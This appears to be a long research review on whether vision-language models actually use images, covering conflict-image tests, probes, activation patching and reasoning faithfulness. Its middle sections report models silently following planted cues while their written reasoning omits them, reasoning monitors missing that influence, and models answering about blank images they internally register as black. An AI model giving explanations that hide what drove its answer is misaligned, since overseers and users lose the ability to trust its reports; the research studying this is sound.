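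Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with images and 60 without. At least 20 of the 80 correct answers must have depended on having the images, because the model got at most 60 of those questions right without them. The test doesn't show how many of the other 60 answers the model read from the images. It could be all of them or none, because the prior and the image can each be enough for the same answer, as with the yellow banana that the model would have called yellow anyway.

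The researchers also suggest comparing the distribution of a model's responses to a type of question with and without images. If the two distributions are about the same, they write, the model is by definition not grounding its reasoning in the image. But a model that does use the images can also produce matching distributions. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs show a yellow banana and ten show a green one. A model that reads every colour correctly will answer "yellow" 90 times and "green" ten times. Without the photographs, it could give the same totals by picking colours at random according to how common they are. To tell whether the model is using the photographs, we have to check whether its "green" answers go with the green bananas.

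Comparing answers with and without the image can still serve as a safeguard. In a companion study on models that read heart scans, the researchers built a system that compared each model's answer with its answer without the scan and with its answers to reworded questions. The whole system's mirage rate fell to zero, and its diagnoses remained as accurate as before. Such a system needs a way to handle correct answers that the prior would also have supplied, because rejecting every answer that stayed the same without the image would discard many accurate reports of ordinary findings.

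A good result on a missing-image test has a similar limit. A model that always reports when an image is missing may still call a green banana yellow when given the photograph. The test also can't show whether an answer depended on the banana's colour, its shape or the table underneath, because removing the image removes all of them at once.

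## What do tests that change the image show?

An altered-image test changes what the image shows rather than removing it, so it can separate the effect of one feature, such as a banana's colour, from the effect of the rest of the photograph. Some researchers collect images that contradict a model's prior, such as photographs of green bananas, and count how often the model gives the answer the image supports. Others edit one object in an image and compare the model's answers before and after the edit.

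### When the image contradicts the prior

*Believing Is Seeing*, by Vijay Vankadaru and Vasha DuTell, uses both methods. The researchers assembled 2,320 conflicts, each pairing an image with a statement that a model would normally complete in a way that contradicts the image. One image shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would usually say "parrot". A conflict counted for a model only if the model gave the expected answer without the image. The main results come from a set of 500 strange synthetic images, of which 391 to 425 counted, depending on the model.

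Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a score called a logit. The study's main measure is the margin between the two candidate answers:

$$\text{margin} = \text{logit}(\text{eagle}) - \text{logit}(\text{parrot}).$$

A margin of 1 means that the model assigns "eagle" about 2.7 times the probability of "parrot". A negative margin means that the prior's answer is more probable.

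The eleven open models gave the image's answer in 64 to 82% of the conflicts. In the three models checked, nearly all of those answers disappeared when a blank grey picture replaced the image, so they came from what the image showed. Prior override accounted for the other 18 to 36%.

Two things made an override more likely, a degraded image and a strong prior. The researchers fitted the formula

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{image's answer})}{P(\text{prior's answer})} = a \ln \tau - b\,\pi + c.$$

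The left side is the log-odds of the image's answer. $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, which equals $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for a blur of $\sigma$ pixels. $\pi$ is how strongly the model favours the prior's answer without the image, compared with the average conflict. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted for each model.

For LLaVA-1.5, an open model, $a$ is 0.31 and $b$ is 0.22. It gave the image's answer in 73% of conflicts, or log-odds of about 1.0. A blur of 8 pixels would subtract 0.31 × ln 65, or 1.29, from the log-odds and lower the rate to 43%. Strengthening the prior by 2 logits would subtract 0.44 and lower the rate to 64%. Both changes together would lower it to 33%. Because the two effects add in log-odds, a clearer image makes the image's answer more likely whether the prior is weak or strong.

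Both effects were reliable on ten of the eleven models. On Gemma-3, the effect of the prior was too small to be sure of. The researchers also strengthened or weakened the prior directly by adding words before the statement, and the answers of the three models they tried this on moved in the predicted direction.

However, the two cues explain only 3 to 10% of the variation in which answer a model gives. Given one conflict where a model gave the image's answer and one where it gave the prior's, the formula identifies which is which 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper suggests that a deployed system could flag the questions where override is most likely. With predictions this weak, it would miss many overrides and flag many questions that the model would have answered from the image.

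### Weighing an image against a text

The evidence that a model adds up its sources is stronger when the image conflicts with a written passage than when it conflicts with the prior. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested four open models on 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage that disagreed. For "What color is the sky?", the picture showed a blue sky and the passage described a grey one. They blurred the picture and replaced words in the passage at random, each to several degrees, and measured the models' preferences.

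The log-odds of the passage's answer should then be

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

The prior $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it has only the question. The researchers measured the evidence from the passage, $e_T$, by giving the model the passage alone and subtracting the prior from its preference. They measured the evidence from the picture, $e_V$, in the same way. For an ideal Bayesian observer with independent sources, both weights $\beta$ would be 1. The models are "biased" because their fitted weights differ from 1.

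The researchers fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted cases where both were. The formula explained 69 to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences. A rival rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. The weights worked almost as well, without being refitted, when the researchers blacked out parts of the picture and made the passage less relevant.

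These figures are much higher than the 3 to 10% in *Believing Is Seeing*, but the two studies predict different things. Barua and colleagues predicted a continuous score and measured how strongly each picture influenced the model on its own. Blur level doesn't capture this, since the same blur may hide a small eagle and leave a large one obvious. The contrast suggests that much of the unexplained variation comes from how much evidence a model extracts from each image. Nobody has tested this directly, because Barua and colleagues left conflicts between an image and the prior for future work.

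Their formula also separates how much evidence a source supplies from how heavily the model weights it. Suppose the passage supplies evidence of 3 for "grey", the picture supplies 1.5 for "blue", and the model has no prior preference. If the weights are 0.6 for text and 1 for vision, the total is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the model still favours "grey", with a probability of 57%. Qwen3.5-4B showed this pattern. It gave text only 56 to 68% of the weight it gave vision, but on photographs of real-world scenes the passages supplied nearly three times as much evidence as the pictures, and the model usually followed the text. A model can therefore report what a passage says without generally neglecting images.

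### Which part of the image matters

*Believing Is Seeing* edited the contradicting object alone to find out what in the image produced the answer. Blurring the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits on average, depending on the model. Turning a region of the same size elsewhere grey lowered the margin by at most 0.13. On ten of the eleven models, editing the object also had more effect than making the same edit to everything else in the image.

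The researchers repeated part of the study on three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models kept the image's answer in 83 to 91% of cases when given only a crop of the object, compared with 30 to 51% when given only a random crop of the same size.

The object's influence was easier to reduce than to increase. Shrinking the object to half its size lowered the margin, but enlarging it didn't raise it, and sharpening it didn't increase how often the nine models tested gave the answer supported by the image. When images were heavily blurred, though, restoring only the object raised the share of such answers by 10 to 35 percentage points. So if a model calls a green banana yellow in a photograph that is already clear, a better photograph is unlikely to help.

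An object edit can still mislead if several features would each support the same answer, because removing one of them may change nothing. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, avoided this by asking for the sizes of objects. A single photograph doesn't determine how tall a microwave is, so a model has to combine imperfect cues, and removing one of them should make a difference. The full benchmark has 10,813 questions. The researchers edited the images for 331 of them, about 70 cluttered scenes in which they had measured the objects with a tape. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10% of the true size, and tested 12 open models:

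| Comparison | Models with a clear effect | Largest effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only a different object visible, instead of only the right one | 8 of 12 | −20.3 points |
| Only the right object visible, instead of a random patch of equal area | 6 of 12 | +15.7 points |
| A thin ring of surroundings added to the object | 5 of 12 | +6.7 points |

The models made little use of the scene's geometry. Warping the image as a distorting lens would, which disturbs its perspective, barely affected accuracy. The researchers also resized the object so that its apparent width changed by a factor of 2.33. The estimates changed, but not in a consistent direction.

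The estimates did depend on the image, mostly on which object was visible. But that dependence may come from recognising a microwave and recalling how tall microwaves usually are. Some of the drop in the first comparison may also come from confusion, because models were asked about, for example, a microwave when only a kettle was in view. ChatGPT 5.5, with no images, was right 36.9% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the best vision-language model with images and 39.3% for one person who estimated the sizes from the photographs. A user who asks "How tall is this microwave?" will probably assume the answer was estimated from the photograph, although an answer based only on typical sizes would be about as accurate.

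### The same pathway with and without a conflict

If override happened through a special mechanism, we could learn little from conflicts about how models read ordinary images. *Believing Is Seeing* examined this with patching. The researchers ran the model on each image and on a greyscale copy, which usually gave a lower margin. They then copied activations from the greyscale run into the original run, one group of layers at a time, at either the image tokens or the position where the model produces its answer. Wherever this reproduced the drop in the margin, the original activations must have been carrying colour information.

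In the early layers, that information was at the image tokens. By the late layers, most of it had reached the answer position. This shift happened between 53 and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models. When the researchers repeated the experiment on nine models with images that agreed with the prior, the shift happened in the same group of layers or the next one. Prior override therefore seems to occur along the same route the model normally uses for image information.

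They also identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to producing the answer supported by the image. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reversed 4 to 25% of the image-supported answers on seven of the eight model designs, while replacing those of random heads reversed at most 6.5%. Amplifying the chosen heads threefold recovered only 12 to 33% of the cases where the model's prior had overridden the image. On a second set of conflicts, the chosen heads did better than random ones on only five of nine models, and amplifying them also turned some correct answers into errors. Thus, when the prior overrides the image, visual evidence that can still be decoded from the activations is hard to turn into a correct answer.

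### Training for dependence on the evidence

*Evidence-RL* tries to build the right dependence in during training. Its score for a region, introduced earlier, measures how much support an answer loses when the region's image tokens lose their specific content. Call this loss $s_{\text{ev}}$ for the region that should contain the evidence, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the losses for comparable regions elsewhere. The method computes

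$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\text{ev}} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The value of $m$ lies between −1 and 1. A correct answer with $m$ near 1 earns a reward of about 1.1, one that depends equally on all the regions earns 0.5, and one that depends much more on the other regions earns slightly less than nothing.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its average score on nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1. The largest gain, from 12.2 to 26.4, was on FREAK, a test of fine visual detail. The gain on HallusionBench, which tests for invented content, was only 1.4 points.

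These benchmarks score whether answers are correct, so the gains are indirect evidence that the answers depend more on the relevant region. The method also takes its regions from boxes drawn around objects without reference to the question. If the question is about a banana's shadow, the box around the banana is the wrong region, and the reward may encourage answers that depend on it.

### Changing the question instead

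Another way to separate reading from guessing is to keep the image and change the wording of the question. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images that each already had a question and had a model write four new ones per image. The model based three of them partly on the original question and the fourth on the image alone.

All eleven models tested did worst on the fourth kind. Accuracy fell from 69% on the original questions to 42% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 50% to 10% for Phi-4 Multimodal. The researchers see this as an early sign that the models had been relying on the wording of the original questions. But when they withheld the images from six open models, accuracy on the original questions was only 5 to 9%. The models could therefore have guessed few of the correct answers from the text alone, too few to explain a fall of 27 or 40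 points.

A simpler explanation is that the new questions are harder. Another model rated their difficulty at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the originals, and human reviewers corrected 43% of the reference answers. Models scored low without the images, so these questions do require them, unlike the benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues found that models kept most of their accuracy without images. The researchers also trained a small model on the new questions, and it improved on all four kinds and on images from other sources. It could have improved by getting better at hard visual questions rather than by relying less on its prior.

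### Does the written reasoning reveal the basis?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text were a reliable account of what the answer was based on, users could read it instead of editing images to find out. Researchers test its reliability by adding a cue that changes the answer, then checking whether the text mentions the cue.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. They put cues in the text by adding a hint, placing asterisks around one option or changing the order of the options. They put cues in the image by writing the hint on the picture, thickening one of the boxes or swapping the objects' positions. Each cue pointed to the right answer in one version of a question and the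 wrong answer in another.

Models trained with rewards for correct answers mentioned relying on a cue more often than the other models, which almost never did. Even the reward-trained models mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text, and they hardly ever mentioned a thickened box or an object's position.

The researchers also looked at cues that occur naturally in photographs. When 12 models classified birds as water birds or land birds, they often relied on the background, and mentioned doing so in 41 to 94% of the relevant cases. When they judged whether a celebrity's hair was blond, most did worse on blond men and on women who weren't blond, which suggests that they used gender as a cue. Only one of the 12 mentioned relying on gender, in 1% of cases. The researchers suspect that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to use. The gender result needs more caution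 because it comes from comparing photographs of different people, and blond men may be harder to classify for other reasons.

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses marks in the image as the cue, and these endorse a wrong answer. The main comparison uses 50 drawings of coloured polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly without any cue. With the marks added, the model chose the endorsed wrong colour in 44 of the 50 cases, and in 40 of those its reasoning never mentioned the marks. In one case, it correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple without the marks, but called it red when they pointed to red. Its reasoning read as if it had seen that colour, so a check that only compared the answer with the reasoning would not have found the error.

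Adding a written hint for the same wrong colour made the model follow the cues more often, in 49 cases. It now mentioned at least one cue in all but six of them, but 35 of the 49 explanations mentioned only the written hint, and eight mentioned the marks. Asking the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't help it resist them. On 40 of the drawings, errors that mentioned no cue fell from six to none, but the model still made 39 errors.

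Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on commercial models with both cues present. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna chose the endorsed wrong answer in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned a cue. It never followed the cues in 48 questions about recoloured photographs. On the polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose the endorsed wrong answer in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned a cue every time. The samples are too small and the procedures too different to rank the models, but both following cues silently and disclosing them occur in commercial models as well as small open ones.

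A reader of the reasoning might still be able to infer its basis from other signs. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) gave four models mathematics problems shown entirely in an image. The only other information was a misleading hint in the text, such as a statement that a professor favoured answer B. A second model then read the reasoning and had to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer or, in a harder version that didn't mention hints, whether the answer was based mainly on the text or on the image.

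The results depended on the models' training. Models trained to reason at length mentioned the hint more often, so the second model could detect its influence if it was told to look for a hint. Without that instruction, it often misclassified their long, fluent reasoning as based on the image. Models without such training mentioned the hint less, but their shorter reasoning often contradicted the image, which revealed the hint's influence. In practice, nobody knows in advance which misleading cue to look for, so the harder version, without the instruction, is closer to a real user's position.

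Researchers can also remove something real from an image instead of planting a cue. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, removed one object from the photograph in each of about 5,300 test items, drawn from some 3,400 photographs, and measured how much this changed the answer probabilities of eight open models. If explanations reflect what matters to the answer, they should mention the removed object more often when its removal has a large effect. The correlation between mentions and effect size was weak, averaging 0.20 and 0.13 on two sets of questions when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered before explaining.

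A cruder score, which penalised a model only if its answer changed and neither explanation mentioned the object, was 86 to 96% throughout. But this score is always high when answers rarely change, so a model whose answer changes in 5% of cases will score at least 95% even if it never mentions the object.

### Edited images and ordinary ones

Editing an image can change a model's answer even if the edit removes nothing. To test this, Menzat and colleagues passed the photographs from 500 test items through the same editing software with instructions to leave the content alone. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answer changed for 8.0% of these items, compared with 13.8% when the software removed an object. When it answered before reasoning, the figures were 3.6% and 9.4%. Removing the object clearly had an effect of its own, but a single changed answer is weak evidence that the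 answer depended on the object.

Other studies need their own controls. Before interpreting the effect of shrinking an object, *Believing Is Seeing* tested cutting it out and pasting it back at its original size, which left the margin unchanged. It also found that a slight blur can seem harmless because some models shrink every image before processing it, which removes most of the blur. The blur therefore has to be applied at the size the model receives.

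Conflict images are also unusual by design. Suppose 95% of the bananas users photograph are yellow and the rest are green, and a model calls 30% of the green ones yellow. That is a serious error rate on green bananas, but it affects only 1.5% of all the photographs. The test also doesn't show whether the model's correct answers about yellow bananas came from the photographs or from the prior.

The shared pathway in *Believing Is Seeing* is some reason to think that findings about conflicts extend to ordinary images. But the paper also found that models' priors still had a strong influence on their answers about natural photographs. It tested three LLaVA models on yes-or-no questions, each paired with two photographs, one for which the answer was "yes" and one for which it was "no". The answer a model gave without an image was therefore right for one photograph and wrong for the other. Accuracy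 was 22 to 37 points lower on the photographs that contradicted this answer.

But turning the relevant object grey now affected the margin only about as much as turning everything else grey. This may be partly because the prior on these questions was mostly a general tendency to say "yes" or "no", rather than an expectation about a particular object. The researchers tried to correct the errors by adding to the models' activations a signal derived from the text-only answers. This raised accuracy on photographs that contradicted the prior but lowered it on those that agreed, and overall accuracy fell slightly. We would expect this if the change had only weakened the models' habit of saying "yes" or "no" without making them read the photographs any better.

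## Does the model register more about the image than it says?

A model that calls a green banana yellow may have misread the photograph, or it may have represented green correctly but produced the wrong word. The difference matters for honesty, because someone who misjudges a colour in poor light makes an honest mistake, but someone who sees green and says "yellow" does not. Belief tests like Ren and colleagues' can't tell these cases apart, because they compare a model's answers only with its other answers. Researchers have therefore looked for the banana's colour in the activations of models that get it wrong.

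### The right answer behind a wrong one

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues tested ten open models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Depending on the model, the final layer favoured the pictured colour over the usual one in 58 to 96% of cases. The researchers also trained probes on layers a tenth of the way through each model. The probes could identify the pictured colour almost as well when the model went on to favour the usual colour as when it favoured the pictured one. The researchers concluded that the models had encoded the pictured colour in both cases and that the failures came later.

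Counting gives similar results. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models on 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right number for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only six of the edited ones. Yet in half of the cases where it gave the usual number for an edited picture, a probe at one or more middle layers assigned more than 50% probability to the number shown. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%.

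*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) looked at errors on ordinary photographs, rather than the edited pictures used in both earlier studies. The questions were about an object's colour, material or shape. The study used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer to produce a ranking of words. If "yellow" ranks above other colours for the image tokens covering a banana, this counts as evidence for yellow. In the two models tested, image tokens come before the question and can't depend on it, so the evidence must come from the image. A simple classifier that combined the rankings from all layers found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

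No probe is perfect, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture, which should hide the evidence, and counted how often the probe then found nothing. If $\mu$ is the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence, then

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{nothing found})}{P(\text{nothing found after adding noise})}.$$

For example, if the probe found nothing in 15% of errors, and in 60% after noise was added, the true share would be at least 75%. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

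The bound assumes that when the evidence is absent, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does after the noise. This could be wrong, because noise hides a banana's shape as well as its colour. If the encoder had lost only the colour, a probe could still predict "yellow" from the banana's shape, and in ordinary photographs that prediction is usually right. The probe would then appear to find evidence more often than it does in the noisy pictures, and the bound would be too high.

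### What a probe may be reading

Probes in general can pick up on something that goes along with the answer instead of the answer itself. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example like the earlier chest tube case. Some of the models it examined answered "no" when asked about a pneumothorax, although a probe could detect the condition in their activations better than chance. But the probe had been relying partly on the chest tube, and it did worse on every model when the researchers excluded positive X-rays that showed one. On one model, its score fell from 0.786 to 0.598, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

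A related problem affects probes that predict whether a model will make a mistake. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that such probes did well on the activations of an image encoder, probably because models miscount more often in crowded scenes. A probe can predict these errors by detecting crowding, without detecting anything about the count.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five attributes on which a model was right at least 93% of the time, while the best of three ways of reading the attribute from its activations reached at most 67%. Three of the five concerned part of a person, such as the hair, which covers only a few image tokens. The probes used an average over the whole object, which may have diluted the information. So a probe's failure to detect that a banana is green doesn't show that the model misread the color.

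### Does the information affect the answer?

Even a probe that decodes exactly the right property shows only that the property can be decoded. The model may not use that information, and testing whether it does requires an intervention such as patching.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied errors on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Across three models, the logit lens ranked the right answer first at some middle layer in 68 to 91% of these errors. Zhang then copied activations from questions a model had answered correctly into runs where it had answered wrongly. The paired questions had opposite right answers, so a patch could not correct an error just by carrying over the other question's answer. Copying a whole layer's activations at one position corrected none of 50 errors in one model, none of 44 in another, and at most one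 of 50 in the third. Copying the output of single attention heads, the components that select which tokens to draw information from, made a clear difference for only one head in one model, and that head did not itself encode "yes" or "no".

The result is a useful warning, but it may be weak evidence about what information the model takes from the image. On a yes-or-no question, a middle layer that always leaned towards "yes" would contain the right answer whenever the model wrongly answered "no", and never when it wrongly answered "yes". Zhang's figures look much like this. The right answer appeared for 95 to 100% of the wrong "no" answers but for fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. If such a lean explains the signal, we wouldn't expect patching it to correct the model.

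The position of the patch matters too. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran the picture of the blue banana through each model and replaced activations with those from a picture of a yellow one. Replacing them only at the last token, where the model produces its answer, switched the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in at most 1% of cases. Replacing them at every token in the same layer switched it in 60 to 84%. Replacing only the image tokens' activations produced most of this effect in every model and nearly all of it in most models, while replacing only the text tokens' activations produced almost none. A patch at one position can therefore fail because the information is elsewhere at that layer.

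This may also explain the ostrich results. Zhou and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the run on the three-legged ostrich into the run on the ordinary one. In the middle layers this barely changed the margin between the two numbers. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B the shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 logits, and it reached 0.301 at the end. The jump came in that layer's attention step, which can bring in information from other tokens. After an earlier patch, the model could still use the ordinary ostrich's image tokens, so the weak effect of those patches doesn't show that the count was unused. But the total effect was small. Replacing the final activations gives the model's output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the average effect of the whole edit, and it multiplies the odds of the correct number by only 1.35.

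The blue banana patches changed answers that had followed the image, so they show that colour information controls the answer when the model gets it right, but not that it has any effect when the model answers "yellow". In those cases the prior might outweigh the colour information, as its 3 outweighed the −2 for green in the earlier example, or the information might have no effect at all. To tell which, we would have to patch the failures and measure the change in probabilities, because outweighed information shifts the probabilities without changing the answer.

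Veikherman and colleagues tried to correct errors by increasing the attention that text tokens gave to the object's region of the image. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where their probe had found evidence for the right answer, and 12% of the others. So the intervention can put some of the unused evidence to use, though it left most of those errors uncorrected. The probe also helps to predict which errors the intervention will correct.

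### Heads that favour the image or the prior

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, 2025) looked for the model components that determine whether the image or the model's prior knowledge prevails when the two conflict. They showed models strange pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence such as "The wolf is howling at the". From the text alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "sun" rose to 26% and "moon" fell to 17%. Across 436 such pictures, the model still favored the word expected from prior knowledge over the word that matched the image in 27% of cases.

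The researchers applied the logit lens to each attention head and picked out the 20 that most favoured the image's word and the 20 that most favoured the prior's. Both groups were mainly in the last layers. About 60% of the first group's attention went to image tokens, compared with just under 30% of the second's. To test whether these heads affected the output, they multiplied the first group's attention to the image by $1-\lambda$ and the second group's attention to the text by $1+\lambda$, only at the last token. A positive $\lambda$ should favour the prior, and a negative $\lambda$ should favour the image.

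With the best positive setting, LLaVA-NeXT chose the prior's word in 74% of cases, a rise of 47 percentage points, and Gemma3, the other model tested, chose it in 83%. With a negative setting, LLaVA-NeXT's rate fell by 11 points to 16%. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had no substantial effect. This shows that the selected heads influence the answer, which a probe alone could not have shown. However, it was much easier to push LLaVA-NeXT towards its prior than towards the image. *Believing Is Seeing* reported the same difficulty, as amplifying heads recovered only a minority of overridden answers.

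Ortu and colleagues also suppressed the first group's attention to the image on POPE. Accuracy did not change, although it fell to chance when they removed the image. They infer that the heads matter only when the image and the prior conflict, but other heads may also be able to do the same job on easy questions. Either way, a model can report ordinary objects correctly without these heads, so activity in them is not a general sign that a statement is grounded.

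### Registering that the image is blank

The studies so far test whether a model encodes what an image shows. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) test the simpler question of whether it registers that there is nothing to see. They put 1,000 questions to each of nine open models, once with the proper image and once with a black image of the same size, which gives 9,000 paired cases. They then applied three measures in order.

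The first, Latent Anomaly Detection, uses six statements such as "The image is completely black" and measures how much more probable they become when the picture is black. If $S(a \mid \cdot)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in statement $a$, then

$$\text{LAD} = \max_a \bigl[S(a \mid \text{black}, q) - S(a \mid \text{image}, q)\bigr].$$

Suppose the tokens of "The image is completely black" have an average log-probability of −5 with a photograph of a banana and −2 with the black picture. LAD is then at least 3. Hong and Quan count the blank picture as registered if LAD is above 1.5, meaning that the tokens of some statement become more than about 4.5 times as probable on average.

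The second measure, the Visual Necessity Score, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the real image:

$$\text{VNS} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid \text{image}, q) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{black}, q)\bigr).$$

They average it over the 30% of tokens where it is largest, and count the image as making a difference if the average is above 1. The third measure is whether the model answers or refuses when given the black picture, as judged by another language model.

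| Category | Blank registered | Image makes a difference | Response to black picture | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Answers | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses | 47.8% |

These figures come from the corrected version of the paper. Earlier versions counted many refusals as fabrications because they compared the probability of the model's response with that of a fixed refusal sentence. A model nearly always assigns a higher probability to its own response, even when that response is itself a refusal.

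"Sycophancy" is a slightly misleading name for the third category, since nobody pressures the model. It covers cases in which the black picture made "The image is completely black" more probable, but the model answered the question anyway. Two people read a sample of responses without knowing the categories. They agreed on 25 of the responses from this category, and judged that 20 of those answered the question directly and gave no sign that anything was wrong with the picture.

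The models differed greatly. Pixtral-12B fell into this category in 71.8% of cases. Size and model generation also mattered:

| Model | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5% | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.7% | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 21.2% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 34.7% | 48.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.4% | 3.9% | 92.7% |
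| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.0% |

Sycophancy rose with size in both Qwen2.5-VL and Llama, but only the larger Llama invented more answers than its smaller version. It answered 76.4% of questions about the black picture, compared with 45.8% for the smaller one. In Qwen2.5-VL this rate fell slightly with size, from 45.8% to 40.4%. The larger Qwen2.5-VL's predictions depended more on the image, so more of its invented answers were classed as "sycophancy" instead of "shortcut". The newer Qwen3-VL models almost always refused. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training is responsible, but they can't separate it from other differences between the generations.

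The boundary between the second and third categories also depends on the threshold for VNS. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowers the share of sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%. Some of the answers counted against the models are also reasonable. For example, a model can answer without a picture when asked what the company Fidelity specialises in. When asked "Is there a skis in the image?", one model replied that there were no skis, which is true of a black picture.

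Hong and Quan also trained probes to tell the black picture from the real one. The probes were at least 99% accurate at the best layer of every model, and at chance when the researchers assigned the labels at random. The result held for Molmo2-4B, which accounts for most of the "perceptual blindness" cases and answered 99.4% of questions about the black picture. "Blindness" is the wrong word here because the model's activations clearly distinguished the two pictures, although this did little to raise the probability that it would say so.

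Training meant to fix the problem widened this gap. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its responses to real images over its responses to black ones. Afterwards it answered 99.7% of questions about black pictures, up from 45.8%. Yet its average LAD had risen from 3.85 to 9.04, which means the statement that the picture was black had become much more available, even though the model almost never acted on it.

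Hong and Quan claim only that the models register the absence of the image, and leave open whether this signal affects the decision. Their results don't directly address the green banana example, since a model can detect a black rectangle without being able to read a colour.

### Does a mirage involve a false image?

A model that describes a scan nobody supplied may be drawing on the wording of the question, or it may have formed something like an internal picture of a scan. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that both happen. They call the first "textual biases" and the second "spurious images", and they think both may also happen when an image is present.

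The researchers first had to label responses given with an image as mirage-like or not. They did this by asking each question again without the image:

- A response is mirage-like if the model gives the same answer without the image, in similar words.
- It is not mirage-like if, without the image, the model says that it can't answer or expresses uncertainty.
- If the model confidently gives a different response without the image, the case is ambiguous and they leave it out.

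They also had a model reword each question four times. Sometimes the rewording changed the label, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. They trained probes on the activations from these pairs in two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, using three sets of questions.

Simple linear probes on the models' main layer activations predicted the label with 57 to 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the response reached 45 to 67%, and did worse than the probes in each comparison. So something beyond the wording seems to separate the two groups, but the difference is modest.

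Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, scored much higher, at 71 to 97%. But the labels came from comparing the model's responses in the same two conditions. If one response describes an X-ray and the other says there is no X-ray, the activations will differ for that reason alone. The high scores may reflect little more than this difference between the responses.

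The labels are also uncertain, because a model that gives the same answer without an image may still have used the image when it had one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe a mirage directly when an image is present.

Their evidence for two kinds of mirage comes mainly from differences between the question sets. Probes did best on VQA-RAD, the radiology questions. There, a language model judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question's text helps a model towards the right answer $a^*$:

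$$\text{PHI} = \log P(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log P(a^* \mid \text{"What is the answer?"}).$$

For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, meaning the questions made the right answer less likely, but 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. The researchers reason that where the text gives little help, the model must have formed a false image, but it could also answer from a weak or mistaken prior. They also trained probes only on the questions that seemed to need an image. These did no better than probes trained on the rest, though they should have if such questions mostly produced one kind of mirage.

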